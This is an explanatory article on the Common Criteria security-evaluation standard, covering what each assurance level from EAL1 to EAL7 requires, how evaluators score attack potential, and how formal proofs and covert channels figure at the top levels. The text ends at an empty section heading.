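# Common Criteria assurance levels and why the highest were rarely pursued

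## What a Common Criteria certificate is and what it claims

The Common Criteria (CC) is an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of information technology products such as firewalls, operating systems, databases and smart-card chips. A government agency that buys a firewall cannot practically audit it, so an independent laboratory examines the product, a national authority checks the laboratory's work, and the authority issues a certificate. More than thirty countries have joined the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), under which they recognise each other's certificates up to a stated limit.

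Many certificates carry one of seven grades, called Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. The grade reflects how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how many security features it has. Very few products have reached EAL7, which requires the vendor to supply formal proofs about the design.

### One firewall, from claim to certificate

The Common Criteria's *Certified Products* list of June 2024 includes genuscreen 8.0, a firewall from the German company genua. Germany's scheme certified it at EAL4+ on 6 April 2023, and the certificate is valid for five years. Any firewall goes through the steps below to be listed.

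The vendor begins by writing a Security Target, the document that states what the product claims to do and which requirements the laboratory will hold it to. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a catalogue of the ways evaluations go wrong, stresses that the laboratory examines what the Security Target contains and nothing else. (Patel tested network and server products at an accredited American laboratory, so the account is first-hand, though it reflects one evaluator under one national scheme.)

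The Security Target first defines what will be evaluated, called the Target of Evaluation (TOE). Everything else belongs to the "operational environment". Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) lets the vendor choose a whole product, part of one, or several products together as the TOE. A firewall vendor might include the packet filter and the administrator's console, but leave out the server that stores the logs and the company directory that checks administrators' passwords. The laboratory would then assume that the directory works, without examining it.

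The vendor then describes the security problem. It lists threats, each with an attacker, an asset and something harmful the attacker might do to the asset. For a firewall, one threat would be an outsider on the internet reaching an internal file server. The vendor also lists any rules the buyer's organisation imposes and the assumptions about where the product will run, such as a locked room and trained, honest administrators. Evaluators take these assumptions as true, and in the standard's words "they are not tested in any way". An evaluator can object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product, but evaluators don't inspect the places where the product will run.

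The vendor then divides the solution between the firewall and its surroundings. The firewall must block traffic that the administrator's rules forbid, and the surroundings must keep strangers away from the console. The laboratory checks only the firewall's part. One reason the standard gives for this split is that checking every control would take time and money and might not be feasible. Another is that someone may already have evaluated the other controls separately.

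Two kinds of requirement follow, and the difference between them matters for everything else about the levels.

- A **security functional requirement** describes something the product must do, such as filtering traffic, locking an account after repeated failed log-ins, or keeping an audit log. The vendor picks these from a catalogue in standard wording and fills in the blanks, for instance the number of failed log-ins. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*, count eleven classes in the catalogue, among them audit, cryptography and user authentication.
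- A **security assurance requirement** describes the evidence that the vendor must supply and the checks that the evaluator must make. These cover design documents, user guidance, testing, vulnerability analysis, and the way the vendor develops and delivers the product.

An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) is a predefined package of assurance requirements. The plus sign in genuscreen's EAL4+ means that the vendor added requirements to the package or raised some of them. The list has four such requirements, including AVA_VAN.4. This code gives the class (AVA, vulnerability assessment), the family within that class (VAN, vulnerability analysis), and the grade within that family (4).

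A vendor can base its Security Target on a Protection Profile, a reusable set of requirements for a common type of product, and claim conformance to it. Groups of buyers, governments or technical specialists write these profiles. A buyer can then compare two firewalls that conform to the same profile, which is hard when each vendor has described the problem in its own way. Some profiles require what the standard calls exact conformance, which means the Security Target may contain only the profile's requirements.

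The laboratory first evaluates the Security Target, checking that the document is consistent and that its requirements would deal with the listed threats. Evaluators then set up the firewall by following the vendor's instructions, since a customer's administrator will have the same ones. The resulting setup is called the "evaluated configuration". The evaluators run tests, look for vulnerabilities, and record evidence for each verdict.

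Patel gives examples of the bench work. In one, a vendor lists twelve cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods) in the Security Target, but the evaluator finds only nine when watching the firewall negotiate connections. In another, the evaluator tests whether the device rejects a deliberately broken chain of digital certificates, and the device accepts it. Correct behavior can also be hard to document. If the device refuses a wrong password over an encrypted link, a recording of the traffic shows that the connection closed but not why, so part of the evidence is the evaluator's own notes.

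When a product doesn't match the claims in its Security Target, the vendor often changes the claims rather than the product. Patel describes testing that stops while the vendor amends the Security Target, which then goes back for review.

The laboratory reports its findings in an Evaluation Technical Report to the certification body, the national authority that runs the scheme. If its reviewers accept the report, the body issues the certificate and publishes the Security Target and a shorter Certification Report. The technical report stays confidential, so outsiders can read exactly what the vendor claimed but must take the detailed evidence on trust. That trust rests partly on the CCRA, which, according to the Common Criteria portal, calls for each certification body to meet "high and consistent standards".

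### What the certificate covers

A pass means the laboratory found that the product met every assurance requirement in the Security Target. This gives a buyer the stated level of assurance that the product meets the functional requirements in the same document. Patel notes that the result covers only one version of the product, in one evaluated configuration (or a small set whose differences are not relevant to security), judged against the vendor's own stated claims.

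Each certificate applies to a specific version of a product. Fortinet, an American firewall maker, holds two certificates that the Dutch scheme issued on the same day in August 2023, one for version 6.4.9 of its FortiOS software and one for version 7.0.7. Certificates for the same version can also make different claims. FortiOS 6.2.7 has two from the Canadian scheme, one at EAL4+ and the other for compliance with a Protection Profile, with no assurance level. A buyer has to read the Security Target to learn what either certificate means, because neither covers the software as a whole.

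It follows that several things people might read into a certificate are not there.

A certified product can still have vulnerabilities. The standard defines a residual vulnerability as a weakness that cannot be exploited in the expected environment but that an attacker with more skill or resources than the vendor planned for could use. Evaluators can pass a product even when they know it has such a weakness.

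A certificate does not cover features outside the target of evaluation (TOE), which may include ones that customers use every day. The standard warns catalogue readers that a product's listing does not mean the evaluation covered the whole product.

The certificate does not cover the next version of the software either, which is a problem for products that need frequent patches. According to Part 1 of the Common Criteria, users will probably find unknown errors once a product is in service. The developer can then fix the product or rewrite the Security Target so that the newly found vulnerability falls outside its scope. Either way, the old result may no longer hold. Under the CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2004), a vendor that changes a certified product can have the certificate maintained or go through re-evaluation. The entry for genuscreen 8.0, for example, shows a maintenance report.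 Since June 2019, the portal has moved certificates to an archive after five years unless the vendor obtains an extension.

Finally, the certificate does not show that the product suits a particular buyer. The standard leaves that judgment to buyers, who should read the Security Target to check that the threats it lists are the ones they face and that their site meets its assumptions. They should also check that their staff installed and run the product according to the evaluated guidance. If any of these checks fails, they cannot rely on the assurance.

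### Functions and assurance are separate scales

Because the levels contain only assurance requirements, a product with very few functions can be certified at a very high level. The clearest cases on the 2024 list are data diodes, hardware devices that pass data in only one direction. Fox-IT, a Dutch company, and Arbit Cyber Defence Systems each have one certified at EAL7+. Microsoft's SQL Server 2022, a database with many more functions, is listed at EAL4+ in one build and at EAL2+ in a later one.

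Singapore's scheme certified Fox-IT's diode at EAL4+ in 2020, and the Dutch scheme certified it at EAL7+ in 2023. Both entries list the same model designations. The later evaluation examined the device more deeply, but its function had not changed.

The Indian government's scheme, Common Criteria India, tells vendors and buyers that a higher assurance level does not necessarily mean better security, only that somebody has verified the claims more extensively. Sun and colleagues agree, except that when two products make the same claims in their Security Targets, they take the higher level to indicate the more secure one. That seems right, but buyers may not often be able to make this comparison, because without a shared Protection Profile each vendor writes its own claims.

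### The line from the Orange Book

The idea of grading products this way came from the American military. By the late 1960s the Department of Defense wanted computers that many people could use at once, including some without clearance to see the classified files on the same machine. A task force under Willis Ware concluded that the technology of the day could not make such a system safe. A second panel, which met through 1972, proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every access to information, protects itself from tampering, and is small enough for people to analyse completely. The requirement for complete analysis led to the later interest in proof.

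Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* recounts that the government at first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria that commercial vendors could build to, with government staff as the evaluators. The Department of Defense opened an evaluation centre at the National Security Agency in 1981. The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, followed in 1983.

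The Orange Book sorted systems into seven classes, summarized below from the official descriptions reprinted in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). The "trusted computing base" is the part of a system that enforces security.

| Class | Name | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | None: for systems that failed to meet a higher class |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Separation of users and data; users can protect their own files |
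| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual accountability through log-in and auditing |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Sensitivity labels on data, and access rules that users cannot override |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal model of the security policy; a carefully structured trusted computing base |
| B3 | Security domains | A reference monitor small enough to analyse and test |
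| A1 | Verified design | The same functions as B3, plus formal specification and verification of the design |

Each step up this scale added both features and scrutiny, except the last, from B3 to A1, which added only scrutiny. The National Research Council complained that the scheme centred on keeping secrets, paid too little attention to data integrity, and gave vendors no reward for security features it did not list. The scheme was of little use to a bank that cared more about altered records than leaked ones.

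France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom separated the two scales in the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), published in 1991. The vendor stated the security functions, and the evaluator graded assurance from E1 to E6. ITSEC also had a verified top class, E6, at which the vendor had to specify the security functions and the architecture in formal notation, consistent with a formal model of the security policy.

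The Orange Book, ITSEC and a separate Canadian set of criteria were all in use, so a vendor that sold in several countries had to have the same product evaluated repeatedly. In the 1990s the United States, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom merged the three into the Common Criteria. It kept ITSEC's separation of functions from assurance, and its highest level was EAL7, as A1 had been in the Orange Book and E6 in ITSEC.

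The 2022 edition was the first major revision since 2017. It moved the seven levels into a separate part with other ready-made packages and added exact conformance to the standard. It also allowed one evaluation to apply different assurance requirements to different parts of a product, so a vendor can have a key-storage module examined more rigorously than the rest. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) replaced the 2022 version of Part 1 in May 2026. It revised the terminology, made corrections and somewhat tidied the rules on conformance claims.

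## What each of the seven levels adds

Each level has a stricter list of requirements, which the standard calls assurance components, than the level below it. EAL1 has 13 components and EAL7 has 26. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) lists all seven levels' components in one table. Each higher level adds components from new families, raises the grade of existing components, or does both. No level drops a requirement from the level below, so a vendor that meets EAL5 has also met EAL4.

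These rows of the table matter most. A dash means that the level has no requirement from that family.

| Family | Subject | EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV_FSP | Functional specification (what each interface does) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| ADV_TDS | Design | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| ADV_IMP | Implementation (source code or hardware drawings) | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
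| ADV_INT | Internal structure | – | – | – | – | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ADV_SPM | Formal model of the security policy | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| ATE_DPT | Depth of the vendor's testing | – | – | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| ATE_IND | Independent testing by the laboratory | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| AVA_VAN | Vulnerability analysis | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Each number is a grade within one family, so a 3 for design cannot be compared with a 3 for testing depth. Some grades are not part of any level. Testing depth, for example, goes from 1 at EAL4 to 3 at EAL5, and grade 2 is used only when someone chooses to add it.

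Secondary accounts don't always match this table. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides by Young, puts formal requirements at EAL5, possibly because the slides follow an older edition. In the 2022 table, the first formal component appears at EAL6. ISO/IEC replaced this part of the standard in April 2026 and corrected some mistakes, but every grade in the table stayed the same.

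### EAL1 to EAL4

At EAL1 ("functionally tested") the laboratory can work without the vendor's help. Evaluators take the product as a customer would receive it, read the guidance and a basic description of the interfaces, and run their own tests. For a firewall, they check that it blocks the traffic it is documented to block. They also search public sources for known weaknesses and try to exploit any they find. The Security Target can be short, listing the functional requirements without deriving them from threats. The level suits buyers who want some confidence that a product works correctly but don't regard the threats to it as serious. The standard suggests using it, for example, to show that an organisation took due care with personal data.

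EAL2 ("structurally tested") needs the vendor's cooperation. Thirteen components are new or stricter, more than at any later step. The vendor must now supply a full Security Target, a basic design, an account of how the product stops attackers from tampering with or bypassing its security functions, and its own test results. The laboratory repeats a sample of those tests and uses the design documents to look for unpublished weaknesses. The vendor must also keep its versions under control and show that customers receive the genuine product. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluators' handbook, gives an example of this last check, in which a vendor signs and encrypts its software before sending it and the evaluators confirm this.

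According to the standard, EAL2 should require no more of a vendor than good commercial practice already does. It is intended for older products whose complete development records are not readily available, and for cases where the laboratory has limited access to the developer.

EAL3 ("methodically tested and checked") adds stricter checks on the completeness of the vendor's testing and on its workplace. The vendor must show that its tests cover the product's security interfaces and that some of them exercise the main subsystems inside. It must also describe its development process and how it protects its development sites. In the sample checklist in the Common Criteria methodology, an evaluator judges whether the fence around the premises is high and strong enough, and notes that the vendor's list of entrances omits an emergency exit that cannot be opened from outside. EAL3 is for buyers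 who want a moderate degree of assurance and a thorough investigation without substantial re-engineering. The vulnerability analysis stays at grade 2, so the laboratory imitates attackers no stronger than at EAL2.

EAL4 ("methodically designed, tested and reviewed") requires the vendor to make available the source code for all of the product's security functions, a design that goes down to individual modules, and a complete description of the interfaces. Evaluators study a subset of the code. They also follow up what the methodology calls areas of concern, which are parts of the evidence that look suspicious although nobody has found a flaw there yet. A typical example is an unnecessarily complex interface. Their search of public sources now extends to conference papers and university theses.

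According to the standard, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be "economically feasible to retrofit to an existing product line", and vendors of ordinary commercial products can reach it with some extra security engineering costs but without much specialist knowledge. A vendor aiming for a higher level should plan for it before designing the product.

### EAL5 to EAL7

From EAL5 onward, the vendor has to change the style of its documents as well as their number. The Common Criteria methodology distinguishes three styles. An informal document uses ordinary language and defines its technical terms. A semiformal document uses a restricted notation in which every expression has a fixed meaning, such as a diagram of a network connection's possible states and the events that move it between them. A formal document adds rules of inference, so that people can prove things about what it describes.

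EAL5 requires a semiformal specification and a semiformal design. The product's security code must have a clear internal structure, and the vendor's tests must cover individual modules. The laboratory's search for weaknesses becomes "methodical", which means the evaluators decide beforehand what evidence they will examine and how. For example, they might commit to checking every interface for ways malformed input could do damage. The level is for vendors who plan for high assurance from the start. The standard says the additional costs, compared with rigorous development without specialised techniques, are probably "not large", but it gives no figures.

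The 2022 text titles EAL5 "Semi-formally verified designed and tested", a garbled phrase that the 2026 edition corrects to "Semi-formally designed and tested". The word "verified" should first appear in the titles at EAL6.

Ten components change between EAL5 and EAL6 ("semi-formally verified design and tested"), against seven at each of the two steps before. The vendor must:

- supply a formal model of selected security policies, the first item on the scale that calls for mathematical logic
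- map all of its security code to the design
- keep that code layered and as simple as possible
- automate its version control completely
- justify that the security of its development sites is sufficient, where lower levels only ask it to identify the measures.

Because the laboratory can trace so much of the code, it can also check that nobody has introduced a back door through the libraries that the compiler pulls in. Its vulnerability analysis reaches the highest grade. In the standard, this level is for "premium" products, which protect high-value assets against significant risks.

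EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested") changes only five components. The vendor adds formal versions of the functional specification and high-level design, with formal arguments that the two correspond. The vendor also tests down to the implementation level and manages development under a life-cycle model with measurable results. The laboratory repeats all of the vendor's tests instead of a sample.

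The vulnerability analysis is the same at EAL7 as at EAL6, so products at both levels have to withstand the same class of attacker. A buyer who pays for EAL7 gets more complete testing and stronger evidence that the design is correct, but no claim that the product resists stronger attackers. Buyers can easily mistake the extra testing and evidence for extra protection.

Evaluators also have less shared guidance at EAL7. The 471-page methodology has about eight pages on how to evaluate the EAL6 design requirement, but only about one on the EAL7 version. The formal functional specification, the deepest grade of testing and the complete repetition of the vendor's tests each get about a page at most. A laboratory presumably has to settle much of its method with the national certification body.

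### What the plus sign allows

The standard uses the term "augmentation" for the changes marked by a plus sign. A vendor can add a component from a family that the level leaves out, or replace a component with a higher one from the same family, but must justify why the change is useful. The standard does not allow a claim of "EAL4 minus" some component, so a vendor that skips one requirement cannot claim the level. A vendor also cannot augment a level in a Security Target that claims exact conformance to a Protection Profile.

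The most common additions concern matters that no level includes. One is flaw remediation (ALC_FLR), the vendor's procedures for receiving reports of security flaws and distributing fixes. Combitech's *Current certifications*, a list from a firm that evaluates products, includes an OpenText authentication product at EAL3 with ALC_FLR.3 and Kyocera office printers at EAL2 with ALC_FLR.2. Vendors have to volunteer flaw remediation because even EAL7 does not require them to fix flaws after sale, which is curious given how much buyers depend on patches.

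Other additions change what the laboratory does to the product. For instance, the genuscreen firewall's package includes AVA_VAN.4, the vulnerability analysis of EAL5. Two products with "EAL4+" on their certificates may therefore have been tested against quite different attackers, and a buyer has to look up the codes to see the difference.

### How evaluators score an attack

The grades of vulnerability analysis correspond to attackers of increasing strength, which the methodology measures in points. When evaluators find a way to break the product's security functions, they estimate the least an attacker would need to find and carry out the attack, and assign points for five factors. More points mean a harder attack, and so a less serious flaw. These are the scores in the 2022 edition (ISO/IEC issued a new edition of the methodology in May 2026).

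| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a fortnight 2; up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
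| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is information that the vendor shares with outsiders under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals hold "critical" knowledge. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many samples the attack uses up. An "easy" window means less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples. If the window is too short for the attack to work, evaluators treat the attack as impossible and don't score it. The methodology's example is an attack that takes two weeks against a key that changes every week.

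The total falls into one of five bands. The last column follows from the grades in the table of levels.

| Total | Strength of attacker needed | Grades that fail | Levels that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | EAL1 to EAL7 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 | EAL4 to EAL7 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 | EAL5 to EAL7 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 | EAL6 and EAL7 |
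| 25 or more | Beyond High | None | None |

In an invented example, a firewall has a flaw in the code that sets up encrypted tunnels, and an outsider can use it to take control of the device. An expert needs seven weeks to find the flaw and build a working attack, which scores 7 points for time and 6 for expertise. She relies on an interface description that the vendor gives only to business partners under a non-disclosure agreement, which adds 3 points. She practises on two second-hand firewalls and then needs a few hours of connection to the target, which adds 1 point. Her ordinary laptop and free software add no points.

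The total is 7 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 17, which is in the Moderate band. The attack therefore defeats AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, so the firewall could not pass at EAL5 or above. It could pass at plain EAL4 with the flaw as a residual vulnerability, but it would fail under genuscreen's package, which raises EAL4 to AVA_VAN.4.

The score describes an attack at one moment. If somebody later posts a tool online that carries out the whole attack, a layman can use it in an afternoon with no inside knowledge, and the total drops to 1, for the short connection to the target. The firewall is the same, but the flaw would now defeat every grade. The methodology notes that people sometimes create attack tools that need little expertise and distribute them freely. A certificate can't account for tools that appear after it is issued.

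The upper bands take less effort to reach than their names suggest. A single expert who works for seven months with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment scores 19 + 6 = 25, which is "Beyond High". A product could contain a flaw that takes that much effort to find and exploit and still pass at every level, including EAL7. Some buyers face opponents, such as intelligence services, who can put more than one expert on a problem for more than seven months.

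The methodology works through an easier case, in which a user logs in with a short number at a terminal that anyone can reach. Users choose four to six digits, and the system forbids repeated digits and simple sequences such as 7, 6, 5, 4. In the worst case the user picks only four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers, less 14 sequences, or 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong attempt, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can enter five numbers every five minutes and never trigger the lock. The attacker needs 2,513 attempts on average, which takes about 42 hours. The total score is 1. The methodology then places the attack below the Basic band, although that band starts at zero in the table. Either way, the mechanism fails at every level.

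These numbers deserve only moderate trust. According to the methodology, the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. For example, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has separate guidance for one class of hardware, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). Evaluators often estimate how long an attack would take instead of carrying it out in full, and two of them could reasonably disagree by a few points, enough to move an attack from one band to the next. Flaws that each look hard to exploit can also be easier to exploit together. The methodology warns about this, but the points system has no rule for combining flaws.

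Evaluators check whether the vendor implemented its encryption correctly, but the vulnerability analysis does not cover weaknesses in the encryption algorithm itself. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, also does not require evaluators to test for vulnerabilities that only an attacker stronger than the assumed one could exploit. Under the same note, evaluators should search the public vulnerability databases again if at least 30 days have passed between the original search and the final version of the report.

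### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

The levels are also ordered by intended use. EAL1 is for cases where the threats are not serious, and EAL4 is for ordinary commercial products that need moderate to high assurance. EAL6 is for high-risk situations where the value of the assets justifies the additional costs. EAL7 is for "extremely high-risk situations", assets valuable enough to justify its higher costs, or both. *The Common Criteria* (Mead, 2006), a guide from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, describes these uses in nearly the same words, so they have been stable for a long time.

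The Common Criteria is an early scheme in which developers must produce more evidence when more harm is at stake. More valuable assets attract more capable attackers, so the product should withstand a stronger attack. If a failure would be worse, the buyer should also want better grounds for believing that the design is correct, even when the attacker is the same. Only this second reason applies to the step from EAL6 to EAL7.

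The standard advises matching the evidence to the potential harm but doesn't enforce this. It gives no figure for "high value" and no test for "extremely high-risk". The methodology notes that the value of an asset is subjective, and that people can rarely work out the probability of an attack from the attackers' motivation. It leaves motivation out of the points system and expects developers to consider it when deciding whether to seek an evaluation and at what level. A vendor whose product protects a valuable asset can choose EAL2, and the certificate will still be valid. It is up to the buyer or whoever writes the Protection Profile to ask for more assurance.

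The Common Criteria presents its levels as a scale that balances the assurance obtained against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it. The standard says that EAL7 is practical at present only for products with "tightly focused security functionality that is amenable to extensive formal analysis". A data diode fits that description, but a general-purpose operating system doesn't, so EAL7 can be impractical even for a product whose failure would do great damage.

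## Formal models and proofs at the top levels

A data diode does so little that its formal evidence is easy to follow from beginning to end. A vendor that seeks EAL7 for one writes four descriptions of the device, each more detailed than the last:

- a security policy model, which defines what counts as a secure state
- a functional specification, which covers what the device does at each interface, such as its two network ports
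- a design, which divides the device into subsystems (a light transmitter, an optical fibre and a light receiver, for instance) and the subsystems into modules
- the implementation representation, meaning the source code, circuit diagrams or chip layout from which somebody could build the device without making further design decisions.

Under Common Criteria (2012), a release of version 3.1 of the standard, the vendor must also show that each description matches the one above it. The policy model comes with a formal proof that the product cannot reach an insecure state. At EAL7 the vendor then proves that the functional specification agrees with the model, and that the subsystem design agrees with the functional specification. The second proof is one of refinement, meaning that the more detailed description never allows anything the more abstract one forbids. Suppose the diode's functional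 specification allows a packet arriving at the low-security port either to come out at the high-security port or to get lost. The vendor must prove that the transmitter, fibre and receiver together cannot produce any other outcome.

The formal descriptions and proofs go only as far down as the subsystems. The vendor describes the modules in semiformal style and maps the source code or drawings to the design, but does not have to prove that the code does what the design describes.

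The standard prescribes no single definition of security for formal models. The vendor models the functional requirements it claims in the Security Target, so the proof can be no stronger than those claims. The step from the written requirements to the model is informal, because nobody can prove that a formula captures the meaning of an English sentence.

In the 2012 text, a "semiformal" document can be ordinary prose if the vendor follows a standard template, uses terms consistently and supplies a glossary. The difference from an informal document is "only a matter of formatting or presentation". A formal document must come with evidence that its rules of proof cannot lead to a contradiction. That evidence matters because in ordinary logic a contradiction can be used to prove anything, including that an insecure product is secure.

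### Which level requires what

The main change between version 2 and version 3.1 was in the policy model. The version 2 column below follows the table in Young's lecture slides.

| Description | Version 2 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy model | Formal from EAL5 | Formal from EAL6 |
| Functional specification | Semiformal from EAL5, formal at EAL7 | The same |
| Design of subsystems | Semiformal from EAL5, formal at EAL7 | The same |
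| Design of modules | Informal at EAL5, semiformal from EAL6 | The same |
| Source code or drawings | No formal evidence | The same |

Common Criteria (2006) was the first release of version 3.1. EAL5 certification required a formal model of the product's security policy under version 2, but no formal evidence under version 3.1. Buyers who compare an old certificate with a newer one could easily miss this difference.

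Version 3.1 also let the vendor list which policies it would model, which is why the description of EAL6 refers to selected policies. Under the 2022 edition, the vendor must model the product's entire security functionality, or the whole of a separately defined part of it, according to Joint Interpretation Library's *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for [CC:2022] transition* (2024), which sets out European certification bodies' shared reading of the rules.

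The certification bodies thought this too hard for complex products and allowed a temporary exception. The maker of a smart-card chip needs to model only the memory management and the functions that load code, where the chip has them. For a Java Card platform, which runs several applications on one card, the minimum is the firewall between applications. The certificate must then identify the level of the whole product and the part the formal model covers. ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025) adopted the same approach for the EU's certification scheme in December 2025. The exception matters in practice because these chips and platforms account for almost all certifications at EAL6 and EAL7 over the past twenty years.

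Laboratories already lacked shared guidance for the top levels in 2013. *Technical Analysis of Available Assurance Techniques* (Courrège, Barrat-Gély and Culat, 2013), a report for the EU research project EURO-MILS, concluded that a laboratory could carry out an EAL5 evaluation from the version 3.1 methodology but needed additional guidance for EAL6. For the formal functional specification at EAL7, the methodology referred laboratories to their national scheme. The German and French authorities had each written notes that filled some of the gaps. EURO-MILS later produced *Used Formal Methods*, which gives evaluators guidelines for checking proofs written in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically.

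### A proof for a one-way link

The following model is invented, and much smaller than a real one, but it has the parts that the standard requires. A link carries files from a low-security network to a high-security one. The state of the system consists of three collections of files:

- L, the files on the low network
- B, the link's buffer, which has room for one file
- H, the files on the high network.

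Every file has a permanent label, "low" or "high", according to the network where it was written. At the start, L contains only low files, B is empty, and H can contain anything. Four actions can change the state.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Write-low | Adds a new low file to L |
| Write-high | Adds a new high file to H |
| Send | Copies a file from L into B if B is empty; otherwise changes nothing and returns an error to the low network |
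| Collect | Moves the file in B to H |

A state is secure if L and B contain only low files. The definition includes B because somebody on the low network might find a way to read the link's memory. The claim is that the system can never leave the secure states, no matter how many actions people take or in what order.

The proof is by induction on the number of actions. The starting state is secure, since L contains only low files and B is empty. Now suppose the system has reached some secure state, and consider each possible next action.

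- Write-low adds a low file to L, so L still contains only low files, and B does not change.
- Write-high changes only H, and the definition of a secure state does not mention H.
- Send either changes nothing or copies a file from L into B. The state was secure, so every file in L is low, and therefore the copy is low too.
- Collect takes a file out of B, which cannot put a high file into B or L.

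Each action leads from a secure state to a secure state, so every state the system can reach is secure. If the vendor added a fifth action that copied a file from H to L, perhaps to return a receipt, the proof would fail at that action, because the file might be high.

This way of reasoning about security goes back to the 1970s. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, a history of computer security in the American military, describe how David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula modelled a computer that holds files at several levels of classification. In their model, a program must not read files above its clearance, and a program that has read a classified file must not write to a less classified one. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system that starts secure stays secure if every change obeys the rules. They thought this made security relatively simple to maintain,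 because designers only had to check one change at a time.

Real systems were harder to model because some programs had to break the rule against writing to a lower classification level. For example, the program that manages a shared printer has to read top-secret files and also send unclassified ones to their own print queue. Designers exempted such programs, which they called "trusted subjects", but then had to show separately that each one would never mix the levels.

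### What the low network can still learn

The link above has a flaw that the proof does not reveal. Suppose a hostile program on the high network is used to leak an encryption key to an accomplice on the low network. The accomplice sends a file to fill the buffer, then tries to send another every second. To signal a 0, the hostile program collects the waiting file, so the next attempt succeeds. To signal a 1, it leaves the buffer full, so the next attempt returns an error. A 256-bit key gets out in a little over four minutes. The theorem still holds because no high file has entered L or B.

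Specialists call this a covert channel, meaning a way of passing information that the security model does not include. MacKenzie and Pottinger distinguish two types. A storage channel uses some stored condition as a signal, as the full buffer does here. Their example is a lock that stops one user from changing a file while another is reading it. A timing channel uses delay. For instance, a program with access to secrets can keep the processor busy until a particular time, and a second program can infer the message from when it gets to run.

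The vendor can close the storage channel by changing the link and proving a stronger property. The new link always replies "accepted" and discards the file if the buffer is full. The low network's view consists of the files in L and the replies it has received. The stronger property is that this view does not depend on anything the high network does. More exactly, deleting every write-high and every collect from any sequence of actions leaves the low network's final view unchanged.

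The proof is again by induction. With no actions, both versions of the sequence start from the same state. Suppose the property holds for some sequence, and add one more action. If the action is write-high or collect, the shortened sequence omits it, but the low network's view still matches in both versions because the action changes neither L nor the replies. If the action is write-low or send, the view changes in the same way in both versions, because the action's effect on L and its reply do not depend on B or H. With the original link, the proof would fail at send, because the reply depended on whether the high network had emptied the buffer.

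With the change, the low network gets no confirmation that its files arrived, so a vendor could reasonably prefer the original link. A proof of the weaker property would satisfy the standard if the Security Target claimed nothing more. Evaluators might still find the leak during vulnerability analysis, but the proof would not help them do so.

MacKenzie and Pottinger report that a 1976 theoretical analysis found that no algorithm can certify an arbitrary protection system as secure. Designers in the 1970s also found that they could not remove every covert channel from a shared computer without slowing it badly. The developers of a security kernel for IBM's System/370 computers accepted channels that were slow enough to tolerate. Version 2 of the Common Criteria had evaluators look specifically for covert channels. Network Computing's *Certification Security Blanket* describes the older levels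 as introducing covert channel analysis at EAL5 and making it more thorough at EAL6. Version 3.1 dropped the separate requirement and left covert channels to the general vulnerability analysis.

### What lies outside the proof

Even the stronger proof concerns only four actions on paper, and the device that the customer installs could differ from them in several ways.

A programmer might have left in the software a maintenance command that copies files from H to L. The model has no such action, so the proof does not cover it. At EAL6 and EAL7 the vendor must map all of the security code to the design, and evaluators should question any code that corresponds to nothing in the design. However, evaluators are not expected to read all of the code. The 2012 text describes this as impractical in almost all cases and unlikely to give more assurance than well-chosen samples.

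The compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, might introduce an error. According to the 2012 text, evaluators also sometimes cannot tell from source code alone what the compiler will produce, because compiler directives can include or exclude whole sections. Vendors therefore have to supply the relevant scripts and tools as well.

The hardware might not behave as the model assumes. If both halves of a link shared a power supply, activity on the high side might cause small voltage changes that somebody on the low side could measure. Timing can also leak information, because neither proof covers it. A link that replied slightly more slowly when the high network was busy would satisfy both proofs while revealing that activity.

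Finally, the assumptions about people and the site might be wrong. The model has no action for an employee copying a secret report from the high network to the low one on a USB stick. Likewise, a proof that assumes L starts with only low files does not apply to a customer whose low network already holds a secret file at installation.

### What verified design meant for class A1

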